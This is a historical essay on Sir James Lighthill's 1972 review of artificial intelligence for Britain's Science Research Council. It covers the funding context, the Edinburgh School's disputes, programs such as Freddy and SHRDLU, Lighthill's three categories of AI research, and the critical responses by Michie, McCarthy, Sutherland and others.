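# The Lighthill Report: Expert Pessimism and the Funding of AI Research

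## British AI research and its public funder before 1973

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research that the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of university science in Britain. The SRC published it in 1973, along with comments by four other scientists. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he saw little reason to fund the basic research between them, above all the building of robots. The next decade was lean for British AI, and writers later called such periods of scarce money and low confidence "AI winters". The historian Jon Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for* that people have long treated Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slowdown.

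The field Lighthill judged was small and young. In 1971 Britain had a handful of AI groups, and the largest, at Edinburgh, was only eight years old.

### How the SRC paid for AI

Parliament set up the SRC in 1965. University scientists applied to it for grants, and committees of specialists read the applications and made recommendations. Each committee belonged to a board that covered a broad area of science, and the boards were under the Council itself, which the physicist Brian Flowers chaired from 1967. Two boards had an interest in AI, the Engineering Board through its Computing Science Committee and the Science Board through its Biological Sciences Committee (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973, *Lighthill Report*). The Engineering Board funded AI as part of its spending on computer science.

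That arrangement suited some AI research much better than the rest. A committee of computer scientists can judge whether a program that reads typewritten characters works and what it would save. A program that models how people remember words is a psychological theory, best judged by whether it matches experimental findings, and computer scientists are not the obvious people to do that. Other research sought general principles, such as how any machine might see or plan. Its supporters expected it to help both engineers and psychologists eventually, but it had little to show either group when the committee met.

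Donald Michie, the founder of the Edinburgh group, had shown the SRC this difficulty in a survey of British computing research he wrote for it in 1965. Agar reports that Michie drew the field as a dumb-bell, with computer science and automation at one end and computer-based research on the brain at the other. He marked the bar between them with a question mark and placed "Machine Intelligence" at the automation end and "Computational Psychology" at the brain end, each close to the bar.

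The researchers also came from varied backgrounds. In 1964 the psychologist Max Clowes and others formed a study group on "Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour" within the British Computer Society. It had 60 members by May 1965. According to *The Early Days of the AISB* (Alonso, 2024), the members included staff of IBM, the Ministry of Aviation, the Bank of England and the BBC, and two of the five steering committee members were psychologists. The Medical Research Council, a separate public funder, was also active in the group during the 1960s.

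### Edinburgh, 1963 to 1971

Michie was Reader in Surgical Science at Edinburgh, which made him an unlikely person to start a computing group. But during the war he had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where he encountered computers and came to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. He had no computer for one early experiment, so he built MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player, out of matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Beads in each box stood for the possible moves, and he added or removed beads depending on whether the machine had won or lost, so that good moves became more likely. Williams, Galanos and Yang, in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, count it as a very early case of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward and penalty.

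In 1963 Michie set up a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. Jim Howe, a psychologist who later ran AI at Edinburgh for almost two decades, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the group became the Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965, with Michie as director, and the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966. By then Michie had recruited Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory from Cambridge as partners. Longuet-Higgins was an eminent theoretical chemist who had become interested in how the brain stores memories, and Gregory was a psychologist who studied perception. The two had been planning their own brain research institute. The three men jointly held a large SRC grant, which paid for the new department.

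Their partnership produced POP-2, a programming language designed by Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall that British AI researchers used for years. It ran on a computer that several people could use at once from their own terminals, only the second such system to open in Britain. Longuet-Higgins and two colleagues published a model of associative memory in 1969 that Williams and colleagues describe as an early neural network. Bernard Meltzer, who had his own unit nearby, gathered a strong team to work on automated reasoning, or getting computers to prove theorems.

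The founders had come for different reasons. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots. Longuet-Higgins and Gregory wanted to understand the mind, and saw the computer as a tool for stating theories precisely enough to test. Each founder ran his own group and had his own name for the work, and Howe writes that disagreement about the nature and aims of AI marred the collaboration from the outset. Temperament may have made things worse. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, described Michie's way of running large projects as "rather swashbuckling".

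There were also more ordinary grievances. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, points to competition for computer time and disagreement over who should do the administration. Gregory had done it as chairman of the department. In 1970 he left for Bristol, where the Medical Research Council was paying for a new laboratory, and someone else had to take over the work. The friction became serious enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department.

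Instead the university replaced the department with a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee. Michie's unit became the Department of Machine Intelligence. Longuet-Higgins's group became the Theoretical Psychology Unit, which Howe says disgusted some local psychologists. Howe took over Gregory's old laboratory, and Meltzer's unit joined as the Department of Computational Logic. The new structure gave each senior figure a separate unit but did not settle their disagreements, and the tensions continued.

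The School had few allies elsewhere in the university to help it through this. It taught only postgraduates, and Fleck thought that its concentration of talent, its publicity and its light teaching load drew hostility from departments with heavy teaching duties.

### The smaller groups

Sussex was the other main centre. Clowes worked there on how a computer could interpret line drawings of solid objects. He showed that the way lines meet at a corner limits which edges can point towards the viewer and which away, so a program can rule out most readings of a drawing before it considers the whole. Stuart Sutherland, who headed experimental psychology at Sussex, also took a close interest in AI. At Essex, Tony Brooker led a new computing department where some staff took up AI. At Aberdeen, Ted Elcock and Michael Foster wrote Absys, a language in which the programmer states what must be true of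 an answer and leaves the computer to find one. None of these groups approached the size of the School at Edinburgh, and to the SRC, AI in Britain was largely the work of that School.

### What the programs did

Much of the AI of the 1960s relied on search. One example is the puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide in a three-by-three frame. A player can reach 181,440 arrangements from any starting position. If each arrangement is a point and each legal slide is a line between two points, solving the puzzle means finding a path from the start to the goal. The Graph Traverser, which Jim Doran and Michie wrote at Edinburgh in the mid-1960s, roughly estimated how far each arrangement it reached was from the goal and continued from the most promising one, so it did not have to try every path. Such a rule, called a *heuristic*, reduces the search but usually does not guarantee the best solution.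 If the estimates are wrong, the program may find a long solution where a short one exists.

Two other projects show how much further researchers hoped to go, and both came up constantly in the arguments of the next few years.

The Edinburgh group built the first version of its robot, Freddy, between 1969 and 1971. It had a video camera and bump sensors, sat on a round platform that it moved beneath itself, and could recognise irregular objects such as a cup. According to National Museums Scotland, which now displays the last version, a 1971 model added a pair of simple hands that hung from a frame above a moving table, and Freddy II followed between 1973 and 1976.

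Freddy II was the version of the robot that assembled toys. Popplestone, one of its builders, explains the procedure in *The Versatile Assembly Program*. Someone tipped the wooden parts of a toy car out of a box onto the table. The parts were pale and the table dark, so the program could tell them apart. A slanted wide-angle camera found where things lay. A second camera pointed straight down at each cluster, and if the program recognised a part, the arm moved it to a reserved space. The program treated anything else as a heap. It looked for a piece that stuck out and planned a grip that would not knock its neighbours. If that failed, the arm grabbed at the whole heap, and as a last resort it pushed straight through. After every attempt, the program checked the table again with the cameras. Once all the parts were in the reserved space, the arm fitted them together, using a force sensor to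 guide each peg into its hole.

Freddy took about 16 hours to build a car and a boat, a task recorded on film. According to the museum, when the team taught the robot to put scattered pieces into a box, it tried to tidy away the box as well. Freddy's achievement was to combine vision, planning and touch to handle real objects in no particular order, whereas a factory machine of the time needed every part in a known place. Howe dates the assembly robot to 1973, and the museum's dates agree, so Freddy had not yet built its car when Lighthill finished writing in July 1972.

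Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for his doctoral thesis, completed in 1971. A screen showed a simulated robot arm and a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and the user typed requests in ordinary English.

When the user asked for the red block, the program first analysed the grammar of the sentence. It then checked its stored facts about the table to see which object "the red block" referred to, and if two objects fitted, it asked which one the user meant. The arm could lift the red block only if its top was clear, so if a green block was sitting on it, the program set itself the smaller goal of moving the green block, which in turn required a free space to put it in. The program kept a record of these goals. If the user later asked why it had moved the green block, it looked up the goal and printed that it was to clear the red one.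 If the user kept asking why, it gave the next goal up each time, until it reached the user's original request.

For 1971 this was startling, and Lighthill himself praised it. SHRDLU worked so well partly because its world was so small. Its store of facts covered everything on a table of blocks, and nothing moved unless the program moved it. Researchers call a small artificial setting like this a *microworld*, and use it to test a program without the complications of real life. Microworlds were a deliberate strategy at MIT. The laboratory's funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, had a section on them, and its immediate goals included both visually controlled manipulation and the understanding of English text. Researchers hoped that methods that worked on blocks would carry over to larger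 domains, but in 1971 nobody had shown that they would.

### The quarrel and the computer

By 1971 the SRC had learned of the feud at Edinburgh. Howe writes that this discord among the School's senior members was why the Council asked for an outside review. He was a head of department in the School at the time, so he was well placed to know how bad relations were, but less well placed to know what mattered most to the Council. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) gives a blander reason, that the Council was receiving a growing number of applications from a wide range of disciplines. The two explanations are broadly compatible. A funder can tolerate quarrelling professors if it knows how to judge their proposals, but these professors disagreed about what the subject was, and the SRC's committees had no common standard to apply.

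The other problem was that Edinburgh was pressing the SRC to buy a large, expensive computer, the DEC-10, which the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation also sold as the PDP-10. Bushell adds that Sussex, too, wanted costly American hardware. The DEC-10 was attractive mainly for its software. Most American AI researchers used it, and programs then seldom ran on any make of computer except the one they were written for. Winograd's SHRDLU ran on a PDP-10, so nobody at Edinburgh could load it onto their main computer, a British Elliott 4130, and try it out.

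Lacking the right computer was a worse handicap in AI than in a field like chemistry. A chemist could repeat an experiment from its published description, but a paper about an AI program left out most of the code, which could run to thousands of lines. Without the right computer, a British group could read about American results but could not easily check them or build on them, and it might spend a year rewriting tools that a colleague at Stanford already had. The case for buying the machine was strong if Britain meant to stay in the field. But buying it meant that the Council had to make one large decision about AI as a whole instead of a series of modest decisions about individual grants, and the members of the School requesting it could not agree on what AI was for.

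## How the review was commissioned and carried out

On 20 September 1971 Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill asking him to look into AI. Lighthill was then Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. Agar concludes from the correspondence in Lighthill's papers at University College London that the SRC steered the apparently independent review before it began. Bushell, the Royal Society archivist, says the SRC gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about what the report was expected to find.

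Lighthill's published account of the commission contains no hint of this. He wrote that the chairman wanted a report from someone outside AI with broad experience of research across mathematics, engineering and biology. The SRC already had specialist advice, and the new report would help "other lay persons such as Council members" prepare to read that advice. He promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to people. He left out a summary because he thought such a report was useful only to those who read all of it.

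Lam (1990), a former civil servant, wrote in *Lighthill 17 years on* that putting a contested question to one eminent person was common practice in the British Establishment. Michie (1990), replying in the same journal in *Lighthill 17 years on*, said that in Britain this person is normally an expert in some other field. He contrasted the American decision in 1966 to stop funding machine translation, which rested on the work of a committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Pierce knew the technology well, so linguists and computer scientists could trust that the committee had not reached its verdict lightly. The comparison is fair on procedure, but it also shows that well-informed judges can do just as much damage to a field's funding.

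### What Lighthill brought with him

Lighthill's subject was fluid dynamics, the study of how gases and liquids flow. His 1952 paper on how moving air makes noise founded the field of aeroacoustics. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he held the paper back for sixteen months to rewrite it so that designers of aircraft engines would understand it. In 1959 he became director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical research centre at Farnborough.

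Agar argues that Lighthill worked throughout his career on the principle that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. In 1962 Lighthill told a meeting of specialists in mechanics that a good school of applied mathematics needs at least some members in close contact with the places where people use the work. In 1977 he was still lecturing on the gap between examination questions, "even 'difficult' ones", and real-world problems. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had taken the opposite attitude in 1940, writing that he had never done anything useful and that his life's work was worth nothing by practical standards.

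Lighthill had also opposed an expensive research programme before. In 1966 he sat on a panel that reviewed the Culham Laboratory, the centre of British nuclear fusion research. He and Frank Jones, an electronics executive who had led the development of a wartime radio-navigation system, wrote a minority report against that research. To a funder, fusion resembled AI in that its equipment was expensive and its benefits were distant. The Culham dissent came five years before Flowers's letter, so Lighthill's severity plainly did not depend on Flowers.

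### Thirty-nine days

Lighthill wrote to researchers at four universities and drew up a further list of outsiders to approach. The list included Gregory, Longuet-Higgins, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, a speech researcher at the General Post Office, phoneticians, and computer scientists such as Roger Needham at Cambridge and Tony Brooker at Essex. His rough notes of the replies show that he also contacted the computer pioneers Christopher Strachey and Tom Kilburn and the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

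Early in 1972 Lighthill visited Edinburgh. One of the people who briefed him was the physicist Alan Cook, who was about to leave for a chair at Lighthill's university. Agar suggests that this may have made Cook particularly frank.

It is less clear how much Lighthill saw of the robot project. In the 1973 symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Michie asked whether someone judging robots should not have asked to see the experimental work during his visit. Seventeen years later, Michie wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but had not wanted the project's leaders to run it or explain it to him. Both accounts can be true if Lighthill looked at the machine but not the research. Either way, he missed an easy chance to learn what the builders thought they were testing.

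Lighthill submitted his report to Flowers on 23 March 1972, six months after the invitation. He later claimed payment for 39 whole days at £12.60 a day, a total of £491.40. That is about eight working weeks, so "two months" was accurate. It was enough time to read widely in a small field, but hardly enough to learn to use its programs.

The published report lists 51 people whose work or comments had helped Lighthill, and the list itself drew complaints. Michie pointed out that Lighthill had never asked five leading American researchers on it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and Alan Robinson, for their views and had only read their papers. The acknowledgement is consistent with this, since it covers published work as well as letters and conversation. But it does not say who supplied which, so a Council member reading the names could easily have assumed that the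 leaders of the field had spoken to him.

McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, had a related complaint. He observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. A reader who doubted one of Lighthill's judgements therefore could not look up the work behind it.

British AI, by contrast, was well represented. Michie and at least six colleagues from the Edinburgh School are on the list, as are Clowes and Sutherland from Sussex. The omission of the Americans still mattered. Michie estimated that the United States was putting at least twenty times as much effort into AI as Britain, and the case for buying a DEC-10 rested on the software that American laboratories had built up. The Americans could best have told Lighthill what that software was worth, and they were not hard to reach. Agar notes that a meeting on Loch Tay brought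 Edinburgh researchers together with others from MIT, the Stanford Research Institute and the Pentagon's research agency, and that the meeting's newsletter for June 1972 printed a letter from Lighthill. His published text is dated July 1972.

### Who read it first

Flowers was the first to read the report, and he replied to Lighthill on 20 April 1972. The next step was for a small group, chaired by Flowers, to consider it. The other members were Broadbent, Needham, Brooker, Sutherland, the physiologist Giles Brindley and Lighthill himself.

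This was a weak check on the review. Lighthill belonged to the group that was to consider his own report, and he had already listed four of the other five members Flowers brought in among his sources. Nobody came from Edinburgh, which had the most to lose. Still, although Needham agreed with Lighthill on the main points, Sutherland wrote a long defence of the research Lighthill wanted to drop, and the SRC printed it.

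The version sent to Flowers included pages about individuals, which the SRC withheld from publication. Lam notes that the public text does not refer to particular research projects of the time, but does not explain why. There were decent reasons to withhold the pages, since few people would want a funder to print one man's opinion of named scientists. But their absence left the researchers arguing with a text that lacked its most specific judgements. In 1973 Michie asked whether the criticism of robot building applied to work in Britain at all and, if it did, why Lighthill had not said so plainly.

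Michie saw at least part of the report before it was published. His papers, now in the British Library, include the first 35 pages of Flowers's submission to the SRC. Someone who signed as "J" had sent him the pages after getting a copy from Freddy Lines, whom Agar takes to be a former colleague of Lighthill's at Farnborough. By August 1972 Michie had written a detailed rebuttal, which he called "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'", after Keats's sonnet on Chapman's Homer. The report's publication is dated to April 1973, so the argument had been going on in private for at least eight months by then.

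Lam had a theory about why a single opinion could count for so much at this stage. He had once served on a government board that assessed research proposals, and was called for jury service in the same period. Both groups were made up of sensible people who had no view of their own on the matter and were grateful when somebody offered a strong one. Discussion then sharpened that opinion until everyone shared it. Lam thought Lighthill's report had worked this way, especially on the great majority who had not read it. He was arguing by analogy and did not claim to have watched the SRC deliberate, but his theory would explain how the report had so much influence through its reputation, even though Lighthill insisted that it be read in full.

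### The other review

The SRC had a second assessment of the same research, and this one was favorable. The Computing Science Committee had set up a panel of computer professionals to consider long-range research, and the SRC published the panel's findings in June 1972 as part of a policy review of computing. The panel recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. According to Michie, the review earmarked three long-range subjects for more support, namely machine intelligence, the structure of computers and the theory of computation.

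In its report, the panel complained that the School's postgraduate course at Edinburgh, the only one in the country, put too much weight on conventional mathematics and logic and missed the subject as Americans understood it. The panel thought the remedy for British AI's faults was to do more AI research and do it better.

Michie stressed the order of events. He read Flowers's preface to the published symposium as showing that the chairman personally commissioned Lighthill after seeing the policy review in draft. On this account, the SRC had already taken expert advice and was about to act on it when the chairman sought and got a different answer. Michie added that Lighthill's report never went to the Council for a decision, so the SRC formally remained committed to backing machine intelligence.

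The second claim is doubtful. Flowers made a submission to the SRC, and Michie had part of it in his files. Michie also names a Council member, the industrial scientist Sir Eric Eastwood, among those who disagreed with Lighthill, which suggests that Council members at least knew what was in the report. His point about the order of events is stronger, but that order has an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one. The panel had considered only the machine side of AI and left out research that claimed to explain the mind. Computer specialists also stood to gain from more money for computing. A chairman might reasonably have wanted a reviewer from neither camp, although steering him then undercut that purpose.

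### Why the verdict was so harsh

Howe traces the review to the quarrels at Edinburgh, and a letter Lighthill wrote in 1982 gives this some support. The SRC's successor was then taking a fresh look at AI, and Lighthill told its chairman, John Kingman, that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven out Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He claimed that "the atmosphere engendered by my Report" had allowed the university to reorganise, with Michie sidelined, and said that Michael Swann, the university's former Principal and one of the 51 names in the 1972 list, agreed with him. Lighthill was defending his record ten years after the event, so his account of the benefits deserves some suspicion. But the letter suggests that he saw the management of one department as part of what he had been dealing with. The quarrels cannot explain why he condemned a whole kind of research, in America as well as in Britain,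 when he could have recommended a new head of department.

The claim that the SRC steered Lighthill is well documented, since Agar worked from Flowers's letters. Bushell adds that the SRC seems to have worried about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted, so Flowers, as chairman, might well have welcomed a reason to refuse. It is harder to show that the steering made any difference. Lighthill had opposed fusion research with no known prompting from Flowers, and there is no earlier, more favourable draft on AI to compare with the one he submitted. The SRC also published the replies to his report alongside it, including Michie's, which one would not expect of a funder that only wanted a justification for refusing.

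Agar's other explanation, Lighthill's belief in practical problems, accounts better for why he judged some areas more harshly than others. He was fairly kind to automation and to computer models of the brain, but hard on the work between them, which had no user waiting for it. Guidance from a doubtful funder might have made him harder on all three. He also drew on his own experience for this judgment. He had chaired the steering committee of a unit that made maps by computer, and he cited the unit as proof that good results come from close study of one kind of data.

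Two facts fit this explanation badly. First, brain research was not practical either, and Lighthill himself described it as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. His principle covers brain research only if it is stretched to mean that research should be judged by something outside itself, such as a factory's needs or a laboratory's measurements. Second, Michie had strong industrial ambitions. In 1969 he and Howe set up a company to sell the POP-2 language, and Howe thinks this company was probably the first business to grow out of an AI laboratory. Agar leaves open whether Lighthill knew of this side of Michie's work, ignored it or set it aside.

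James Fleck, whose 1982 study of British AI both Agar and Michie use, thought established disciplines were defending their territory. The best support for this is Lighthill's view that automation belonged with computing and control engineering, that brain models belonged with neurobiology and psychology, and that the two could have separate funding and departments. If the SRC followed his recommendations, the older disciplines would get the money and the people, and AI would no longer exist as a subject. The members of the small group under Flowers also came from those older disciplines. But the disciplines did not all agree. The computing panel wanted more machine intelligence, and Sutherland, who headed a psychology department, thought it would be a disaster to fund automation without the basic research.

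Lighthill's later testimony comes closest to Fleck's reading. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, he said that his mission had been "damping down the enthusiasm" for progress through cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each group could concentrate on what its own field needed. Michie objected that British AI had no neurobiologists to cooperate with at the time, and supposed that Lighthill was using the word loosely to include psychologists such as Gregory. Lighthill's account of his motives may have changed in the fourteen years since the review, but the letter to Kingman contains the same complaint, that people wanted AI "to dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. In that letter, the territorial argument is hard to separate from the practical one.

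## What the Lighthill report argued

Lighthill's survey, the longest piece in the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, divides AI research into three kinds. One tries to automate useful tasks, and another tries to explain the brain. Both have clear aims but little to do with each other, so AI is one field only if the third kind, which Lighthill called building robots, connects them. Robot building had disappointed people most. Programs had worked only where their programmers supplied detailed knowledge of one subject. Lighthill therefore expected the successful research to move closer to the subjects it served, while robot building would lose prestige and then money, and AI would break apart.

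### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered programs meant to replace people in particular tasks. Some tasks were industrial or military, such as reading handwriting, recognising speech and assembling products. Others were scientific, such as proving theorems or working out the structure of a chemical. He thought people should judge this work by much the same criteria as any other automation.

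Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, including models of how people see, remember and use language. Lighthill considered this a normal way to build theories, since physicists and chemists also developed theirs on computers.

Researchers in both categories talked about pattern recognition, language and learning. Lighthill thought the shared terms made the categories seem to overlap more than they did, because a machine that reads typed addresses need not read them the way a person does.

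The unity of AI therefore depended on category B, whose letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" in an unusual sense, to mean a device that imitates some human abilities without replacing people in any useful work. A machine with a camera and an arm could be a robot in this sense, as could a chess program or SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks, but a machine that did a useful job on a production line could not. According to Lighthill, supporters of category B justified it mainly by its benefits to the other two categories. Engineers might learn general lessons about automatic devices, and psychologists might understand a human ability better once a machine could imitate it.

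Lighthill called these serious arguments. He also wondered whether men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, an idea he described as highly uncertain. His case did not depend on it, but Michie (1990) still quoted it seventeen years later in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*.

The map was largely Michie's. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from the dumb-bell diagram Michie had drawn for the SRC. But Michie had kept machine intelligence inside the automation end, whereas Lighthill put robot building on the bar between the ends. Michie had also drawn a question mark on his diagram, which Lighthill in effect answered with a no in his survey.

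### The evidence on automation

Lighthill compared category A with what engineers had achieved by ordinary methods over the same years. His main example was the automatic landing system made by Smith's Aviation. It used classical control, continually measuring how far the aircraft had strayed from its path and correcting the error. It landed aircraft better than human pilots did, and the Air Registration Board certified it after demanding evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Another British firm sold machines that used conventional programming to measure metal grains and blood cells on microscope slides.

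Comparing AI with the landing system was somewhat unfair. As McCarthy pointed out, radio signals guided the system to a runway that was guaranteed to be clear, so it didn't need to recognise anything. Still, the example was a useful warning to funders that a task can demand great skill from people without requiring AI.

AI's record looked poor by comparison. Recognising print had been surprisingly hard, and recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Speech programs worked only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and Lighthill thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. Machine translation was the most notorious failure. The American review of 1966 had condemned it, and Lighthill saw nothing since then to change that conclusion. Recent research made him more pessimistic, because programs seemed to handle language only if they stored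 detailed knowledge of the subject, and a commercial translation program would have to handle almost any subject.

Researchers had begun work on theorem proving with better grounds for hope. Logicians had shown that, for a large class of statements, a mechanical procedure will eventually find a proof if one exists, and a computer could run that procedure. In practice, the number of possibilities to search grew so quickly that faster machines hardly helped. Lighthill called this the *combinatorial explosion* and named the failure to recognise its implications as a general cause of AI's disappointments.

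Researchers had responded with heuristics, rules that determine where a program looks first. Lighthill defined a heuristic program more narrowly, as one that stores a large amount of human experience with the type of problem. On that definition, the success of heuristics weakened the more ambitious claims of AI, because the people who wrote the program had supplied the intelligence.

Lighthill's best example of success was DENDRAL, a program that helps chemists identify compounds. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules of a sample and measures the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL uses these measurements and the compound's chemical formula to list the molecular structures that fit both, with the most plausible first. Lighthill attributed its success to very careful study of how structures relate to spectra.

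He also praised the programming languages that AI researchers had invented. With list-processing languages, programmers did not have to decide in advance how much memory each part of a program would need. Other languages offered automatic backtracking, in which a program returned to an earlier point and tried another approach when one failed. Programmers outside AI valued these languages, and Lighthill credited the languages to category B as well as category A. He added that ordinary computing laboratories had also produced excellent languages.

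### The evidence on brain models

Category C had also achieved less than its researchers had hoped, but Lighthill thought it had changed how psychologists approached their problems. Writing theories as programs had helped them separate those that might be true from those that could not be made to work. He thought the best research came from experimental psychologists who knew their data well and then learned to build models.

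The only achievement Lighthill named in category C was the concept of a visual buffer store, a short-lived memory for what the eye has just seen. Sutherland replied that psychologists had borrowed the concept from computer science and confirmed it by experiments that involved no programming. Lighthill also noted that some of the most remarkable discoveries about the visual cortex had needed no computer models. His approval of category C therefore had weaker support than his approval of automation, where he could cite a working program such as DENDRAL.

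Lighthill was harsher about the teaching programs that some researchers hoped to build, which would compose new material in ordinary English and respond to a pupil's difficulties. He thought this required so much computing power and programming skill that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start.

### The evidence on robots and chess

Lighthill was most critical of machines that combined a camera with an arm. He said they used a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a plain background. Getting eye and hand to work together even about as well as an octopus can learn to do was a formidable engineering problem. He described reports from all the world's centres for this research as disenchanting, but did not name the centres or cite the reports.

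Some theorists had concluded that they could study reasoning without a physical robot. They had programs work from a description of the blocks on a table or the position in a game. Lighthill found many of the results ingenious, but he argued that these programs, too, succeeded only when the programmers had put in substantial knowledge of the particular problem. General problem-solving programs, in his view, interested psychologists but performed disappointingly on actual problems.

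Lighthill used chess as a test case. Chess has so many possible positions that a computer's speed does not guarantee a win. Computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory to help sell their machines, so the research had not lacked money. After about 25 years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and chess masters beat them easily.

The chess programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that combined many features, which people had chosen and weighted. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence was human and that the machine contributed speed and reliability. That is a fair description of who did what, but it does not settle whether the research was worthwhile, because finding out how to express a chess player's judgment in a form a machine can use is itself a research result.

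Lighthill recognised that it might be fairer to judge category B by its achievements than by its early promises. He used the promises anyway, because people were still making them. Scientists he described as able and respected had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human being, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Others had concluded that a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century. Lighthill sided with the pessimists, writing that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

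The letters were a good reason to distrust those scientists' forecasts but a weaker one to dismiss the research, since people can be badly wrong about how soon they will succeed and still discover something on the way.

### The postscript on SHRDLU

SHRDLU was the hardest case for Lighthill's argument. He reported that some researchers had shared his view of AI until Winograd's thesis on the program appeared, and had then become optimistic again about AI as a single field. He answered them in a postscript to his section on past disappointments.

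Lighthill found the thesis a pleasure to read, unlike most AI papers, and called it a triumph of human intelligence. He accepted that SHRDLU was a robot in his sense, which made it an outstanding piece of category B work, and that it had succeeded far beyond anything the builders of hand-eye machines had managed.

Scale was one of two reasons Lighthill did not change his verdict. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for SHRDLU to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table. The subject was so narrow that the program could resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about the scene. A wider subject would require many more facts, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method. SHRDLU therefore fitted his rule that programs succeed through detailed knowledge of one small domain. His objection was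 strong as long as no one had shown that methods developed in microworlds could be extended to wider subjects.

Lighthill also thought Winograd's thesis mattered most to psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, which he had placed in category C. It had encouraged the view that people use their knowledge of a subject throughout the process of understanding a sentence. This part of his reply was weaker, because he had insisted that models in category C needed close contact with experimental data, yet he cited no experiment that compared SHRDLU with human speakers. He credited the program to category C because of its influence there, even though Winograd had built what Lighthill himself called a robot.

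### The forecast and its limits

Lighthill predicted that the field would split over the next 25 years, which he called "fission". Researchers in category A would work more closely with control engineers and specialise in particular industries. He cited a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly, and the history of computer-aided design, where general research had given way to separate systems for separate industries. Researchers in category C would move closer to psychology and neurobiology. Some robots would become practical machines and join category A, while others would become models of human abilities and join category C. The more general robots would keep falling short, and category B would lose prestige and eventually funding.

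Lighthill reminded readers that his was a lay person's view. He made no costed recommendations and left decisions on individual projects to the SRC's boards and committees, which would also have the 1972 computing review and a report on neurobiology. He considered speculation beyond the end of the century too uncertain to mention or to use in a funding decision, and he did not claim that human-level machines were impossible.

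He also wanted his survey to start an argument. Where military agencies paid for AI, he wrote, scientists tended to hide their disagreements in the hope of more money for everyone. He thought a poorer country such as Britain could not afford that and should compare different informed views before deciding.

### How the categories favoured the verdict

Lighthill asked what category B had contributed to the other two categories. He did not ask what the categories had contributed to an understanding of intelligence in general, because he did not list that as an aim. McCarthy's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) defines AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals embody them. McCarthy complained that Lighthill did not recognise this idea "even as a proposition to be refuted". Other researchers defined category B differently, but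 the omission matters whichever definition is best. Lighthill's scheme gave the general study of intelligence no value of its own, so he did not have to show that it was worthless.

Lighthill's definitions also tended to move successes out of category B. A robot that became useful would count as category A, and one that explained human behaviour would count as category C. Only robots that did neither would remain in category B, and those would be unlikely to impress a funder.

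Lighthill's assessment of a project depended heavily on which category it fell into, and this was not always clear. He named automated factory assembly as possibly one of the most promising parts of category A, and hand-eye machines as among the most discouraging parts of category B. Freddy II, the Edinburgh robot that assembled toy cars, fitted both descriptions. A reader could reasonably have put it in category A because of its relevance to factories, or in category B because it worked with toys. Lighthill's critics also disagreed about where he had drawn the boundaries. McCarthy thought he had put computer chess in category A, while Michie correctly read him as putting it in category B.

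Lam, who broadly sympathised with Lighthill, granted in Sparck Jones and Lam's *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* that the classification "mapped only too well on to the judgements". He still thought that categories A and C might be the worthiest, which is possible but needs an argument independent of the classification.

Lighthill said he would judge category B by its own aims, and he took its aim to be a general-purpose program that could solve many kinds of problem. In 1972 nobody had come close to writing one, and dividing the field into different categories would not have changed that. This is the strongest part of his case, and it gave the SRC good reason to refuse money to anyone who promised such a program soon.

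The Lighthill report gave much less reason to abandon the research between automation and psychology. Lighthill credited that research with some of the useful programming languages. His main finding, that programs need detailed knowledge of their subject, was also a general claim about intelligent programs, and he reached it by comparing programs for chemistry, chess and language across all three categories. An engineer concerned with one industry, or a psychologist concerned with human memory, would have had little reason to make that comparison.

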